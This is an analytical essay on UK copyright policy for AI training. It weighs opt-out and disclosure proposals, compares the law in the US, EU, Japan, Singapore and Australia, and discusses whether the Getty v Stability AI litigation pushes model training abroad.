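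Newton-Rex's second objection was that most people never opt out. He had run an opt-out scheme at an AI company, and fewer than 10% of those who could have used it did. He thought the rest had missed the email or hadn't understood what it meant. His figure comes from one scheme at a company he didn't name, and some of those people may not have minded. Website owners, by contrast, do seem to use the tools they have. Cloudflare's figures for 2025, which the UK government cites, show that robots.txt files blocked AI crawlers completely more often than any other crawlers. A composer or illustrator whose work sits on other people's sites has fewer such tools.

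The developers who feared too many opt-outs were describing a system that was easy to use, while the creators who feared too few were describing an awkward one. However it is designed, option 3 seems unlikely to give developers much new material and creators effective control, unless most owners turn out not to care whether developers use their work.

Microsoft pointed out that most of the world's billion or more websites have nobody actively managing them, and that a developer can't easily trace the author of an old comment or the owner of an out-of-print book. A rule requiring permission stops developers from using any of this material, even though many of its owners may not object. This is probably the best argument for some kind of copyright exception, but it doesn't justify using the work of a composer who does object.

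OpenUK answered that owners should publish only what they were happy for others to mine. That may be fair to someone who runs a website, but Newton-Rex did not publish the choir's recording. Startup Coalition made the familiar argument that developers abroad would train on British work anyway, but such training limits the effect of the present law as much as it would limit the effect of an opt-out.

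A reservation that covered every copy of a work would meet the objection better. Rights holders asked for this, but developers wanted opt-outs to apply only where and when they collected a work. OpenAI argued that it cannot remove what a model has already learned, so a reservation should affect only future training. It also disliked having to check for new reservations before each training run. These are real difficulties, but the kind of opt-out most developers were willing to accept would not protect Newton-Rex's choir.

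Researchers without an obvious stake were not much more hopeful about an opt-out. CREATe's *Copyright and AI* (2025) concluded that it would be technically hard to implement, raise costs and create barriers for new companies. CREATe wanted permission to remain the default, with a wider exception for research before a product reaches the market. The British Copyright Council's *BCC Copyright and AI Submission* complained that the European opt-out had created ambiguity for both AI providers and rights holders, and OpenAI said much the same.

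### What developers would disclose

An owner who opts out needs a way to find out whether developers have respected the opt-out. More than 90% of those who answered the government's question about this wanted developers to disclose the sources of their training material. Technology companies also said they favoured transparency, but they usually meant a voluntary and fairly general description.

Microsoft offered to name its crawlers and describe in broad terms the types of data and large collections it used. Website owners could then check their records for those crawlers, but they would not learn of copies the developer had obtained from someone else's site or from a ready-made dataset. Microsoft rejected disclosure of individual sources, partly on the ground that courts should judge infringement by how closely an output resembles the original. But in the UK, making the training copy can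 itself infringe, and an output may show no sign of it. Microsoft's approach might be sensible in a country with a broad copyright exception.

Sinclair made a similar argument to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee in December 2025, saying that rights holders could find infringing outputs without knowing what had gone into the model. At the same hearing, Walker called a transparency mechanism "essential" to the option 3 package, though techUK wanted the requirements to be proportionate and to vary with the type of AI. OpenAI was more suspicious, believing that rights holders wanted disclosure mainly to gain leverage in licensing talks and to start lawsuits. They might well use it for both, but that is hardly improper if they have a legal right to enforce.

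Startup Coalition objected to a requirement to disclose sources. It told the government that software could not identify individual works accurately and that startups couldn't spare staff to check the results. It predicted that new companies would leave the market. OpenUK thought the cost of disclosure would be minimal, because a program that copies a page for training can also record its address. It was willing to make a copyright exception conditional on full disclosure of sources, backed by regulation.

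Both may be right, because they were estimating the cost of different things. It costs little to record a web address, but much more to work out who owns the text, the photograph and the song on that page. Some respondents to the consultation suggested a compromise in which developers would publish a list of the datasets they had used and give details of particular works only to owners who asked. OpenUK's point suggests that a startup could afford to publish the list, at least.

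### A retailer under the four options

In its evidence, Microsoft mentions a retailer that wants to fine-tune a model on customer feedback to improve its products. Such a retailer might sell camping equipment, work entirely in the UK and start with a model that somebody else trained in the United States. It might have years of reviews on its own website and want to add several hundred thousand more from other shops and hiking forums.

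Some one-line reviews are probably too slight for copyright to protect, but a detailed account of a leaking tent may well qualify, and the customer who wrote it normally owns the copyright. For reviews on its own site, the retailer should first check its terms and conditions. If they already give it a licence broad enough to cover fine-tuning, it doesn't need an exception. Otherwise, it can reword the terms for future reviews.

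Under option 0, the retailer would infringe copyright by downloading protected outside reviews without permission, because the research exception doesn't cover its commercial purpose. It could ask the forums for a licence, if their own terms allow them to grant one, or do without the reviews. It could also have the work done abroad, although the UK government thought firms fine-tuning on specialist data were less able to do this than developers of large models.

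Under Option 1, the retailer would still have needed the same permissions, and it might have had to publish what it had used. More seriously, it might have lost or waited longer for the American model it relied on. An idea raised under this option was to apply UK copyright rules to models trained abroad as well. If Parliament had done so, the supplier might have withdrawn the model from Britain or released it late.

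Option 2 would suit the retailer best. It could copy any review it had lawful access to, even if the forum had opted out of AI use in its robots.txt file. The forum could still block the retailer's crawler or put the reviews behind a login. The exception would cover only the copying, so the ordinary rules on infringement would apply if the finished model reproduced somebody's review in an advertisement.

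Under option 3, the crawler would have to check each site for signals reserving rights and leave out whatever the owner had reserved. If a few big forums held most of the reviews and all of them had opted out, the retailer would have to ask for licences again. The customer who wrote about the tent would have little say over how her review was used, because the forum controls the robots.txt file. The forum might leave her review open to everyone, or block crawlers and sell access to it.

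Under Microsoft's narrower opt-out, whether the retailer had to respect reservations would depend on what it was building. A program that sorts complaints into broken zips and leaking seams is not generative, so the retailer could ignore the reservations. It would have to respect them if it wanted a model to write product descriptions. The retailer would probably fine-tune one language model to do both jobs, so it is unclear which rule would apply.

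Microsoft's second example was a media company that wants to fine-tune a model on its "own legally acquired archives". If the company owns the copyright in the whole archive, it can do this under any of the four options. But many archives also contain pictures by freelance photographers who sold the right to print them once. Under option 0, the company would need those photographers' permission unless their contracts already covered the new use. Under option 2 it might not, although rights holders argued that lawful access for one purpose should not permit mining for another. Option 3 would let the photographers refuse, but many took their pictures long before anyone thought of asking, and a physical print can't carry a robots.txt file to signal a refusal.

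## Do rival countries give AI developers more freedom?

Ali and Walker's case in City AM depends on the claim that the United States, Japan, Singapore and the European Union "already all offer more supportive environments" on copyright. They conceded that the American framework was "contested in the courts". That uncertainty matters to developers, who need to know what they may copy and how likely a court is to rule against them later. British law lets commercial developers copy very little without permission, but its limits are fairly clear.

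### The United States: four factors and no formula

American law has no exception written for AI or for data mining. A developer who copies without permission has to rely on fair use, a defence in section 107 of the US Copyright Act. The court weighs four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Judges ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning roughly that it serves a different purpose from the original or adds something new.
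2. The nature of the work. It is easier to justify copying a factual summary than a poem.
3. How much of the work the defendant took, compared with what the purpose required.
4. The effect on the market for the original or on its value.

Congress gave no formula for combining the fair use factors. A developer that copies whole novels for a commercial product may still win if its purpose is different enough and the copies don't take the place of the books. It usually finds out whether its use was fair only after it has copied the books and been sued.

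Three trial judges ruled on AI training in 2025, and a summary by Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, listed the same three decisions the following July. The earliest went against Ross Intelligence, a startup that built a search engine to answer lawyers' questions with passages from judgments. Anyone may copy American judgments, but Ross also needed examples of questions matched with good answers. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos and took many of the questions from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Westlaw's editors write a short summary, called a headnote, of each legal point in a judgment, and the contractor found it easy to frame questions from these.

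Judge Stephanos Bibas held in February 2025 that copying 2,243 of the headnotes was not fair use. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), he thought harm to a potential market for AI training data counted against Ross, whether or not Thomson Reuters had used its own data to train AI.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the decision in the first American appellate ruling on AI training. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which the copier "aspired to be a direct competitor". Ross had argued that its customers never saw a headnote, only passages from public judgments. This failed, Brinsa (2026) explains in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, because Westlaw and Ross both used the headnotes to help people find law, so the court considered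 the copying "minimally transformative, at best". Ross could have written its questions from some ten million free judgments, and the court said that "[u]nlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying".

Ross's software did not generate text, so the ruling does not decide whether a company may train a chatbot on books. It also binds trial courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. Still, it should worry the firms that Startup Coalition represents more than it worries OpenAI, because a small company that adapts a model to one profession, using that profession's reference works, is much like Ross. Ross closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, and lost the appeal five years later.

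### Seven million pirated books

The developers' best result came in San Francisco in June 2025, and it cost the winner $1.5 billion.

Three authors had sued Anthropic for using their books to train its Claude models. Anthropic had bought printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, and had also downloaded more than seven million files from pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup considered the training, the scanning and the pirated collection separately.

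Alsup held that the training was fair use, calling it "transformative—spectacularly so". The authors had not alleged that Claude gave its users infringing copies of their books, but they feared it would help people write competing ones. He compared this to complaining about schoolchildren who learn to write well. The scanning was also fair use, since Anthropic had paid for each book and merely replaced a paper copy with a digital one. But it was not fair use for Anthropic to keep the pirated books as a permanent general library, including books it might never train on.

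Alsup then let the authors represent other owners of the pirated books in a class action. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, and the class covered several hundred thousand works, so Anthropic could in theory have owed tens of billions of dollars. It settled in 2025, before the trial.

A federal court approved the settlement on 22 July 2026. Koopman (2026) reported in *Anthropic payout piles pressure on UK ministers in AI copyright row* that it is worth about $3,000 a title before legal fees, split equally between author and publisher. At that rate, the total would cover roughly half a million titles. The British publisher Bloomsbury has more than 14,000 of them, which would be worth about $42 million before fees, with half going to the authors.

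Both sides overstated what the outcome showed. Dan Conway of the Publishers Association told Koopman he hoped it would show developers worldwide that they "must obtain permission and license works for AI training". But Anthropic paid for how it acquired and kept the books, and Alsup had ruled that it needed no licence to train on them. Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, said that Alsup's ruling on training "remains the law today". However, that ruling is one trial judge's view, which other judges may reject, and no appeals court reviewed it because the parties settled.

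On Alsup's reasoning, an American developer can nonetheless buy a second-hand novel for a few dollars, scan it and train a commercial model on it without the copyright owner's permission, which a developer in Britain would need.

### A second judge and the Justice Department

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case in the same federal district. Thirteen authors had sued Meta over its Llama models. Meta won, but Chhabria wrote that training on protected books without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. He was worried about "market dilution", in which a model trained on romance novels, for example, might produce so many new ones that the originals sold badly, even if it copied no sentence from them. He rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren because no child can produce competing books at that speed. The authors lost because they had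 brought almost no evidence of such harm. In his table, Contreras attributes the loss to "poor lawyering".

Both judges thought training was highly transformative, so copyright owners' chances depend heavily on the dilution theory. If other judges accept it, the fourth factor could decide most cases about generative AI. If they reject it, owners will have to show that a model reproduces their work or that they have lost licensing income.

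The American government has sided with developers, more openly as the year went on. In the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published two days after the UK's decision, the White House said it believed that training on copyrighted material did not break copyright law, but that the courts should settle the question and Congress should do nothing to influence them. But Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn had already published a draft bill declaring that unauthorised training is not fair use, Complete Music Update (2026) reported.

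On 1 September the US Justice Department filed a statement in the combined lawsuits that the New York Times and other publishers have brought against OpenAI in New York. *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) collects the main passages. Government lawyers called the dilution theory "deeply flawed", arguing that copyright does not protect a writer from competition by new works in the same genre. They also argued that a licensing requirement would help the biggest companies, since only they might have the capital to pay. Startup Coalition had told the British government much the same. The lawyers added that compulsory payment would put American companies "at a competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). British lobbyists say Britain has to compete with American law, and the American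 government fears losing its lead if that law tightens.

*Scoop* (Fischer and Flynn, 2026) reported that the filing surprised important parts of the government. The filing also conflicts with a 2025 report in which the US Copyright Office endorsed the theory of market dilution. *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (Sag, 2026) called the filing "a huge victory for OpenAI" but noted that the judge was free to ignore it. Sag, a law professor, has defended this kind of copying for over a decade and agrees with most of the filing, so he had no reason to understate its importance.

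In October the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, replied in support of the publishers. It told the New York court that a market in AI training licences already exists and that the law recognises the loss of that market as a harm. It also argued that the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against the Andy Warhol Foundation had weakened the older cases that developers rely on. In that decision the Supreme Court found that a new artistic treatment of a photograph was not enough when both pictures served the same commercial purpose.

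Another case in California shows how hard the result is to predict. Universal Music and other publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics, and Judge Eumi Lee held a day-long hearing on fair use on 21 October. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* described her as apparently open to the defence. Nine days later, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which outputs were at issue. As of 5 November, American courts had still not settled the matter (Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*).

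### The European Union: permission until the owner objects

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive is the model for the British government's abandoned option 3. It requires member states to let anyone copy works for text and data mining, including for profit, on three conditions:

- The person has lawful access to the work.
- They keep the copies only as long as the mining requires.
- The owner has not expressly reserved the right "in an appropriate manner". For works online, this includes machine-readable means.

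Article 3 of the EU directive contains a separate exception for scientific research by universities and cultural institutions, and copyright owners cannot opt out of it. Britain left the EU before the deadline for putting the directive into national law, and never adopted it.

European legislators finished the directive before generative AI was a commercial product, and some rights holders argue that the legislators never meant it to cover training such models. The EU's AI Act of 2024 weakens that argument. It requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting reservations under Article 4 of the directive, which suggests that Article 4 applies to training.

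German courts have started to define the limits. A photographer, Robert Kneschke, sued LAION, a non-profit that had downloaded one of his pictures while compiling a dataset of almost six billion captioned images. The picture was on a stock agency's website whose terms, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated downloading. Hamburg's higher regional court found for LAION in December 2025, holding that a prohibition in prose was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION made the copy. Software can now read prose quite well, so the same terms might count as a valid opt-out today.

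A Munich court had been tougher a month earlier, in GEMA's case against OpenAI. It held that the exception covers copying in order to analyse works, but not a model that has memorised song lyrics and can repeat them. If higher courts agree, a developer could respect every opt-out and still infringe copyright because of what its model memorised. A Hungarian court has also referred a case to the EU's Court of Justice, in which a press publisher is suing Google over its chatbot's answers. It asked whether training legally counts as copying and, if so, whether Article 4 permits it.

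In one respect the EU is stricter than Britain. Under Recital 106, in the explanatory preamble to the AI Act, a company selling a general-purpose model in the EU should respect European opt-outs wherever it trained the model. British ministers declined to attempt anything similar. Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, wrote that legislators drafted the recital to stop exactly what the Justice Department was defending. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but are not binding on their own, so the reach of this one is open to argument.

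The European Parliament wants stricter rules. On 10 March 2026, it voted 460 to 71 to pass a resolution calling for EU copyright law to apply to every generative model on the European market, for detailed disclosure of the works used in training, and for payment to their owners. The resolution has no legal force, since only the European Commission can propose legislation. The directive provides for a Commission review no earlier than June 2026, and technology companies and rights holders are both lobbying over what should change. The future of the European exception was therefore already in some doubt when Ali and Walker cited it eight days after the vote.

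### Japan: copying that nobody enjoys

Japan's exception is Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019. It lets people use a work in any way they need to, provided their purpose is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or feelings expressed in it or let others enjoy them. The article gives data analysis as an example of a permitted use. Someone can therefore use software to count how often one word follows another in a novel, because the purpose isn't to read it for pleasure. Commercial developers have the same freedom as universities, and copyright owners have no statutory right to opt out.

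The article does not apply if the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", given the kind of work and how it is used. Under the interpretation that Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs published in 2024, a developer who copies a database sold for data analysis without paying is probably outside the exception, because the copying destroys the market the database was made for. The agency also thought that a developer could have more than one purpose. Someone who fine-tunes a model on one illustrator's drawings so that it will reproduce recognisable parts of them intends people to enjoy those parts, and cannot rely on the article. Copying her general style would be different, since copyright does not protect style.

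The agency's interpretation does not bind judges, and Japanese courts have had little chance to test it. The big newspaper groups Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi sued the American AI search company Perplexity in 2025 for copying articles to answer users' questions. Those lawsuits are more about retrieval than training, but they may show how much weight the courts give to harm to copyright owners.

Japan's reforms have so far focused on disclosure. In December 2025 the government published a draft voluntary code under which AI companies would describe their training data and crawlers, or explain why they had not. The code would leave Article 30-4 unchanged. Newspaper publishers have asked for stronger protection, including that AI companies respect publishers' refusals to let their work be used.

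### Singapore: no opt-out, but no paywall-jumping

Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 has the most detailed rule of the four. Section 244 permits copying for "computational data analysis", which section 243 defines to include using a work as an example to improve a computer program. The Act's example is training a program to recognise images. The exception covers commercial use, and section 187 voids any contract term that would exclude it. Singapore also has a general fair use defence, which a developer could try if the exception did not apply.

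Developers must meet strict conditions on how they get and handle their copies. They need lawful access, which under the Act rules out getting round a paywall. They may not use the copy for any other purpose, and may pass it on only to check results or for joint research. If the source was an infringing copy, the developer is generally protected only if it didn't know that. Anthropic's purchased and scanned books might well have qualified, but its downloads from pirate libraries would have been much harder to defend, as they were in California.

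Website terms of use create one difficulty. Under the Act, a person who breaches a database's terms to get in does not have lawful access, but terms that exclude the exception are void. A ban on AI training in a website's terms therefore presumably has no effect. The effect of a ban on all automated access is less clear, because it would rule out crawlers without mentioning analysis.

The Singapore Academy of Law (2026), a body for the country's legal profession, addressed these problems in a January report on reforming the exception. The report discusses access in breach of contract, machine-readable instructions on websites, outsourcing, and whether the exception covers each stage of developing a model, from collecting data to safety training. It also considers the use of a work's "expressive elements", which matters for generative AI because a model that writes stories learns from more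 than the facts in the stories it is trained on. The academy thanked people from Microsoft, a software lobby group and the book publishers' association for helping with the report. The report is a proposal from lawyers, and Singapore's Parliament has no duty to act on it.

### Australia said no

City AM's list leaves out Australia, perhaps reasonably, since few people would count it among Britain's closest rivals in AI. But Australia's legal system is similar to Britain's, and its government has considered the exception that techUK wants.

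Australia has no general fair use defence and no exception specifically for text and data mining. In August 2025 its Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic reform, asked whether to introduce a text and data mining exception, and technology companies argued for one. On 26 October the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled it out. She asked an advisory group of copyright owners and technology companies to consider other questions, including whether to set up a collective scheme for paid licences or leave licensing to voluntary deals. In December the Commission advised the government to watch how the market developed before changing the law.

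Australian researchers are in a slightly worse position than British ones because they have to rely on older provisions on research or study for text and data mining, and the Australian Parliament did not design those provisions for copying at this scale.

### Who is freer than Britain, and who is surer?

The British camping retailer wants a model that can sort the complaints in other sites' reviews. If it moved its fine-tuning abroad, the legal advice it got would depend on the country.

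A company that wanted to train a model on forum reviews to sort complaints could probably go ahead in Japan, unless a forum sold its reviews as a dataset. In Singapore it could use any forum it had lawful access to, though its lawyers would want to read the forums' terms. In Germany it would have to leave out forums that had opted out. In the United States it would have a good fair use argument, because sorting complaints is a different purpose from publishing reviews. That argument would be weaker if the company used the model to run a rival review site. In Australia it would need permission, as it does in Britain.

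| | May a company train commercially without permission? | More permissive than the UK? | More certain than the UK? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | If a court finds fair use | Probably, for lawfully acquired works | No |
| European Union | Unless the owner has opted out | Yes for training; stricter on imported models | No |
| Japan | Yes, unless the purpose includes enjoyment or the use unreasonably harms the owner | Yes | About the same |
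| Singapore | Yes, with lawful access and limits on sharing copies | Yes | About the same |
| Australia | Generally no | No, and slightly stricter for research | About the same |

Ali and Walker were therefore right about permission in Japan and Singapore, and in the EU for training done there. They were probably also right about the United States, though the UK government was more careful in its March report, describing training in the places it named, including the United States, as "lawful (or argued to be lawful)" under certain conditions.

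The rival countries' laws give much less support to techUK's repeated request for clarity. Japan and Singapore clearly permit ordinary large-scale training, but the limits of that permission are uncertain. Britain's prohibition is arguably just as clear for ordinary training and just as uncertain at its limits. Developers would prefer the permission, but it is not noticeably clearer. The United States, which the British industry most often holds up as the competitor to match, is the least predictable of the five, and it could become much freer or much stricter once appeals courts rule on generative AI.

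## How could copyright law send AI work and investment abroad?

Looser rules in Japan or the United States matter to Britain only if developers move work there to take advantage of them. Lobbyists argue that a company needs a licence to copy protected works in Britain for commercial training, but UK copyright law doesn't apply to copying in another country. The company can therefore train its model in Virginia, for example, and offer it to customers in Leeds. The training computers are then in Virginia, and techUK expects jobs and investment to end up there too.

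The legal half of this account is mostly right, and a long court case has tested it. The economic half is much shakier.

### Getty's pictures and Stability's computers

Stability AI is an English company best known for Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions. Getty Images, which licenses photographs to newspapers and advertisers, sued it in London in January 2023, alleging that Stability had copied millions of its pictures without permission to train the model. Stability accepted that it had used at least some of them.

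The location of the copying was a problem for Getty's claim against Stability AI. According to the High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Stability trained on parts of LAION's dataset, which lists the web addresses and captions of images, so it had to download the images first. Stability said it had stored its copies on a cluster of Amazon's computers outside the UK, and had made further temporary copies there in the memory of the chips that did the training. Getty pursued its claim about training through weeks of evidence in June 2025 but dropped it shortly before closing submissions, accepting that it had no evidence that any of the training took place in Britain.

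As a result, no British judge has decided whether training on protected work without a licence infringes copyright. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith later had the court's order record that Getty had pursued the claim to the end of the trial and then abandoned it, so that nobody could suggest she had ruled on it. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that AI companies can train abroad and "UK copyright law will not reach them".

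Vinous Ali of Startup Coalition told the Communications and Digital Committee that Stability had been "able to demonstrate" that none of its training took place in the UK, and that it had trained lawfully in the United States. But Stability never asked for a ruling on where it had trained, and the judge made none. Once Getty had dropped its claim about training, the judge also had no reason to consider whether the training was lawful in the country where it happened.

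### Why the model was not an infringing copy

Getty also alleged secondary infringement under sections 22 and 23 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which bar a business from importing, possessing or distributing an "article" that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". Under section 27, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that this applied to Stable Diffusion because making the model in the UK would have required copying Getty's pictures there.

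Smith accepted part of the argument. She held that an electronic file in cloud storage could be an article, rejecting Stability's claim that an article must be a physical object. If only physical objects counted, owners would lose their protection whenever somebody dealt in files instead of discs.

She rejected the rest because an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point. Getty relied on an earlier case about a memory chip that held Sony's data for a fraction of a second. The chip was an infringing copy during that time, but Stable Diffusion's weights had never held a picture. The judge considered them only the product of patterns the model had learned in training. The weights of the early versions fit in a 3.44-gigabyte file, while the images in the full LAION dataset take up about 220 terabytes, about 64,000 times as much.

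This result depended heavily on what Getty conceded. Experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical versions of some training images, but Getty didn't claim that the model had memorised any of Getty's pictures, and the judge saw no evidence that it had. A copyright owner who could prove memorisation might win even on Smith's reading of the Act.

Training AI abroad does not protect a company from every European court. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), an article in the Freelance, a branch newsletter of the National Union of Journalists, describes a Munich ruling against the American music generator Suno. The judges applied American fair use rules and found that Suno had infringed copyright by training in the United States. They could do so because German law lets the music rights society GEMA sue in Germany, which may not help a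 British photographer.

For now, a developer faces little risk under UK copyright law for training a model abroad if the model stores no copies of the training material, but needs licences to do the same work in Britain. The law firm Mills & Reeve thought this could discourage companies from training in the UK, and techUK says essentially the same.

### What a reversal would do

Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. In the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she called the dispute a "pure question of law" on which reasonable lawyers might differ. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the hearing, at which Getty was to ask the judges to find Stability liable after all. The judges do not appear to have given judgment by 5 December.

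The main question is whether an infringing copy has to be an actual copy. Mills & Reeve also expected argument over whether Smith was right that Stable Diffusion contained none of Getty's works. Popple and Acton (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, said the court would not decide that point, which seems more likely given Getty's concession at trial.

If Getty won on the main question, a court would still have to decide whether making the model in the UK would have infringed copyright, as Slaughter and May pointed out. Getty abandoned more or less the same question in 2025.

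If Getty won on that as well, training abroad would lose much of its legal advantage. Lewis Silkin (2025) wrote that the opposite ruling could have made any UK download of a generative model trained on unlicensed work an infringement. In March, ministers declined to legislate for something similar. All the versions of Stable Diffusion in the case have since been retired, so the decision matters more to other companies than to Stability.

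A reversal could also mean that the law discourages companies from running models in Britain, as well as from training them there. The rules on importing and possessing appear not to cover a model that stays on a foreign server while British customers use it over the internet. Stability offered one version of Stable Diffusion only in this way. If downloading the weights to Britain became risky, a company might run its model in Dublin instead of Slough.

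### Unclear, or clear and unwelcome?

techUK made two complaints in its March reply to the Lords committee. One was that other countries offer "more predictable environments". The other was that British law is more restrictive than its competitors'. The two need different remedies. A company that suffers from uncertainty would benefit from a firm answer, even if the answer were no, while a company that suffers from restriction wants permission and may put up with some vagueness to get it. The industry's fondness for American fair use suggests that it minds the restriction more.

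Rights holders reply that the law is clear and developers dislike it. CCIA's Matthew Sinclair came close to agreeing at the Lords hearing in December 2025. Viscount Colville, who works in television, told him that broadcasters have to clear the rights in everything they use, however complicated that is. Sinclair answered that this would be impossible for a model trained on billions of sources. He accepted that developers make copies during training, though he called the copying "non-expressive", and said this was why people understood an exception to be necessary. He later added that without one, "no one is training here anyway", which suggests that companies do understand the law.

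No British court has confirmed the rights holders' position, though Smith's judgment gives them some encouragement. She described the storing of images during Stable Diffusion's development as the "reproduction" of copyright works, which the Act restricts. But she was explaining why the storage didn't turn the model into an infringing copy, so her remark doesn't settle the law on training in Britain.

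The main uncertainties are about imported models, which the Court of Appeal may soon clarify, and about what Parliament will do. The government's pause prolongs the second and leaves the current restriction on training in force without tightening it. A company that wants to fine-tune a model next month can ignore the pause, since it has to follow the present law whatever ministers decide later. The pause matters more to a developer planning a data centre that will operate for twenty years, who wants to know whether customers will be allowed to train models there. Ministers could remove that doubt by promising never to create a copyright exception for AI training, but that would confirm the restriction.

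### Companies that build on other people's models

Most British AI startups don't train large models, and the law affects them quite differently depending on what they do. The last column of the table applies if Getty wins its appeal and a court then finds that making the model in Britain would have infringed copyright.

| What the company does | Under the present law | If Getty wins on both questions |
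|---|---|---|
| Builds a product on a model that runs on a foreign server | No licence needed for the model's training data | Probably no change |
| Downloads a foreign model and runs it in the UK | Lawful if the model has never contained copies | May infringe, if the company has reason to know how the developer trained it |
| Fine-tunes a downloaded model in the UK on its own or licensed material | Lawful on the same condition | The fine-tuning material is fine, but the original model may not be |
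| Fine-tunes a downloaded model in the UK on other people's work | Needs permission for that work | Still needs permission, and the original model may infringe too |
| Trains a large model from scratch in the UK | Needs permission for everything protected | No change |

The first kind of startup has little reason to leave because of copyright, since it doesn't copy training data itself. It might, for example, sell software that summarises medical notes by sending them to an American company's model. Its main worry is that the American company might withdraw from Britain, which is more likely if the UK tightens its rules on foreign models.

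Copyright law is an obstacle for a startup that fine-tunes models on other people's work. It may not need to move much, since it can rent computers abroad and keep its office in Manchester, but it still has to ensure that nobody copies protected material in Britain.

Ali's best example was the university spinout. She told the Lords that researchers can mine protected work for non-commercial research, but the exception no longer covers them when they start a company. They may have to license the material, replace it or repeat the work in another country just as they are looking for investors. Britain seems more likely to lose a business this way than through the departure of a large developer that was already training elsewhere.

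### "Primarily a deployment market"

techUK's warning that Britain could become mainly a deployment market already describes the position for the largest models, which developers mostly train in the United States. An exception would therefore have to bring training to Britain, which is harder than persuading existing work to stay.

techUK's economic point is that training creates steady demand for computing power, which in turn supports data centres. But companies also need computers to run a finished model, every time somebody asks it a question. Running a model requires none of the training data, so the present restriction on copying gives companies no reason to avoid doing it in Britain. They don't have to do it here either, of course. Stability served British users of its DreamStudio website from computers outside the country. A deployment market might bring Britain plenty of data centres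 or rather few, depending on the cost of electricity and how close to its customers a company needs to be.

techUK also argues that restrictions at home don't stop developers abroad from training on the same material. Getty's case supports this. Getty could afford a long trial, and Stability admitted using some of its pictures, yet Getty won nothing for the training. A freelance photographer would have even less chance. Sinclair drew the conclusion that it makes no difference to the creative industries whether a developer trains in Britain or America.

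That claim is overstated, because some of the copying happens in the UK. A company that fine-tunes a model in Bristol on a photographer's pictures needs her permission under current law, but might not under a new exception.

The pending appeal gives British copyright owners another reason to resist an exception. Getty's claim against an imported model depends on showing that making the model in the UK would have infringed copyright. Under a broad exception for commercial training, making a model here would generally be lawful, so a claim against an imported one would usually fail. UK restrictions do little about training abroad while Smith's ruling stands, but they could become the basis for claims against foreign models if the Court of Appeal overturns it.

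### Copyright, electricity and chips

The weakest part of the industry's argument is the assumption that copyright has much influence on where developers train their models. Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords committee, asked all three lobbyists how copyright compared with computing power, energy, capital and skills. techUK's Antony Walker thought it was "of pretty equal relevance". Sinclair said the factors were connected, and that a bad copyright regime could undermine the government's work on energy and skills. He cited an estimate from a study CCIA had commissioned. Ali called copyright "a ceiling to our ambition" and said that £2 billion of government spending on AI and faster planning decisions would not be enough if startups lacked data.

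If Ali is right that a country needs all these things together, changing copyright law won't bring much AI training to Britain while electricity is too expensive or chips are too scarce. Her argument therefore supports a copyright exception only as part of a larger programme.

The location of AI training abroad also shows that a permissive copyright law is not enough to attract developers. Japan and Singapore explicitly allow commercial training by statute, while American developers rely on fair use, a defence whose application to AI training is still being decided by judges. Yet developers train mostly in the United States, which also has the biggest AI companies and a great deal of capital. America's permissive approach to copyright may have helped too.

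Walker told the Lords that British energy costs, often called prohibitive, are less of an obstacle for small models and refinements to existing ones, which can be just as valuable. This is a fair point, and copyright probably does matter more in decisions about that kind of work. But it weakens techUK's argument about infrastructure, because work that uses little electricity also creates little demand for data centres. An exception for fine-tuning might bring Britain some useful products and a few good companies, but it would be a poor way to create large-scale demand for computing.

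Jobs don't have to be in the same country as the computers, either. Stable Diffusion grew out of research at universities in Munich and Heidelberg. Stability, an English company, gave two of the researchers access over the internet to its Amazon cluster, which was in a third country. One of them later became Stability's head of research while living in Germany.

Copyright law might also lead companies to move staff abroad. An expert witness in the Getty case said that developers typically keep the training data on a desktop or laptop during the early stages of their work. A developer who does this in London has a copy of the data in the UK. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell a company to keep the engineers who handle the data abroad, even though they could control the training computers from anywhere.

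### What companies say about their own decisions

The lobbyists mostly speak for developers in general terms, so it is unclear what developers themselves say. techUK attributes its warning to "our members" without naming any. Walker told the Lords that if Britain made a company give away its trade secrets, its lawyers would say "Go and train the model in the US", but his example was hypothetical and concerned disclosure rules.

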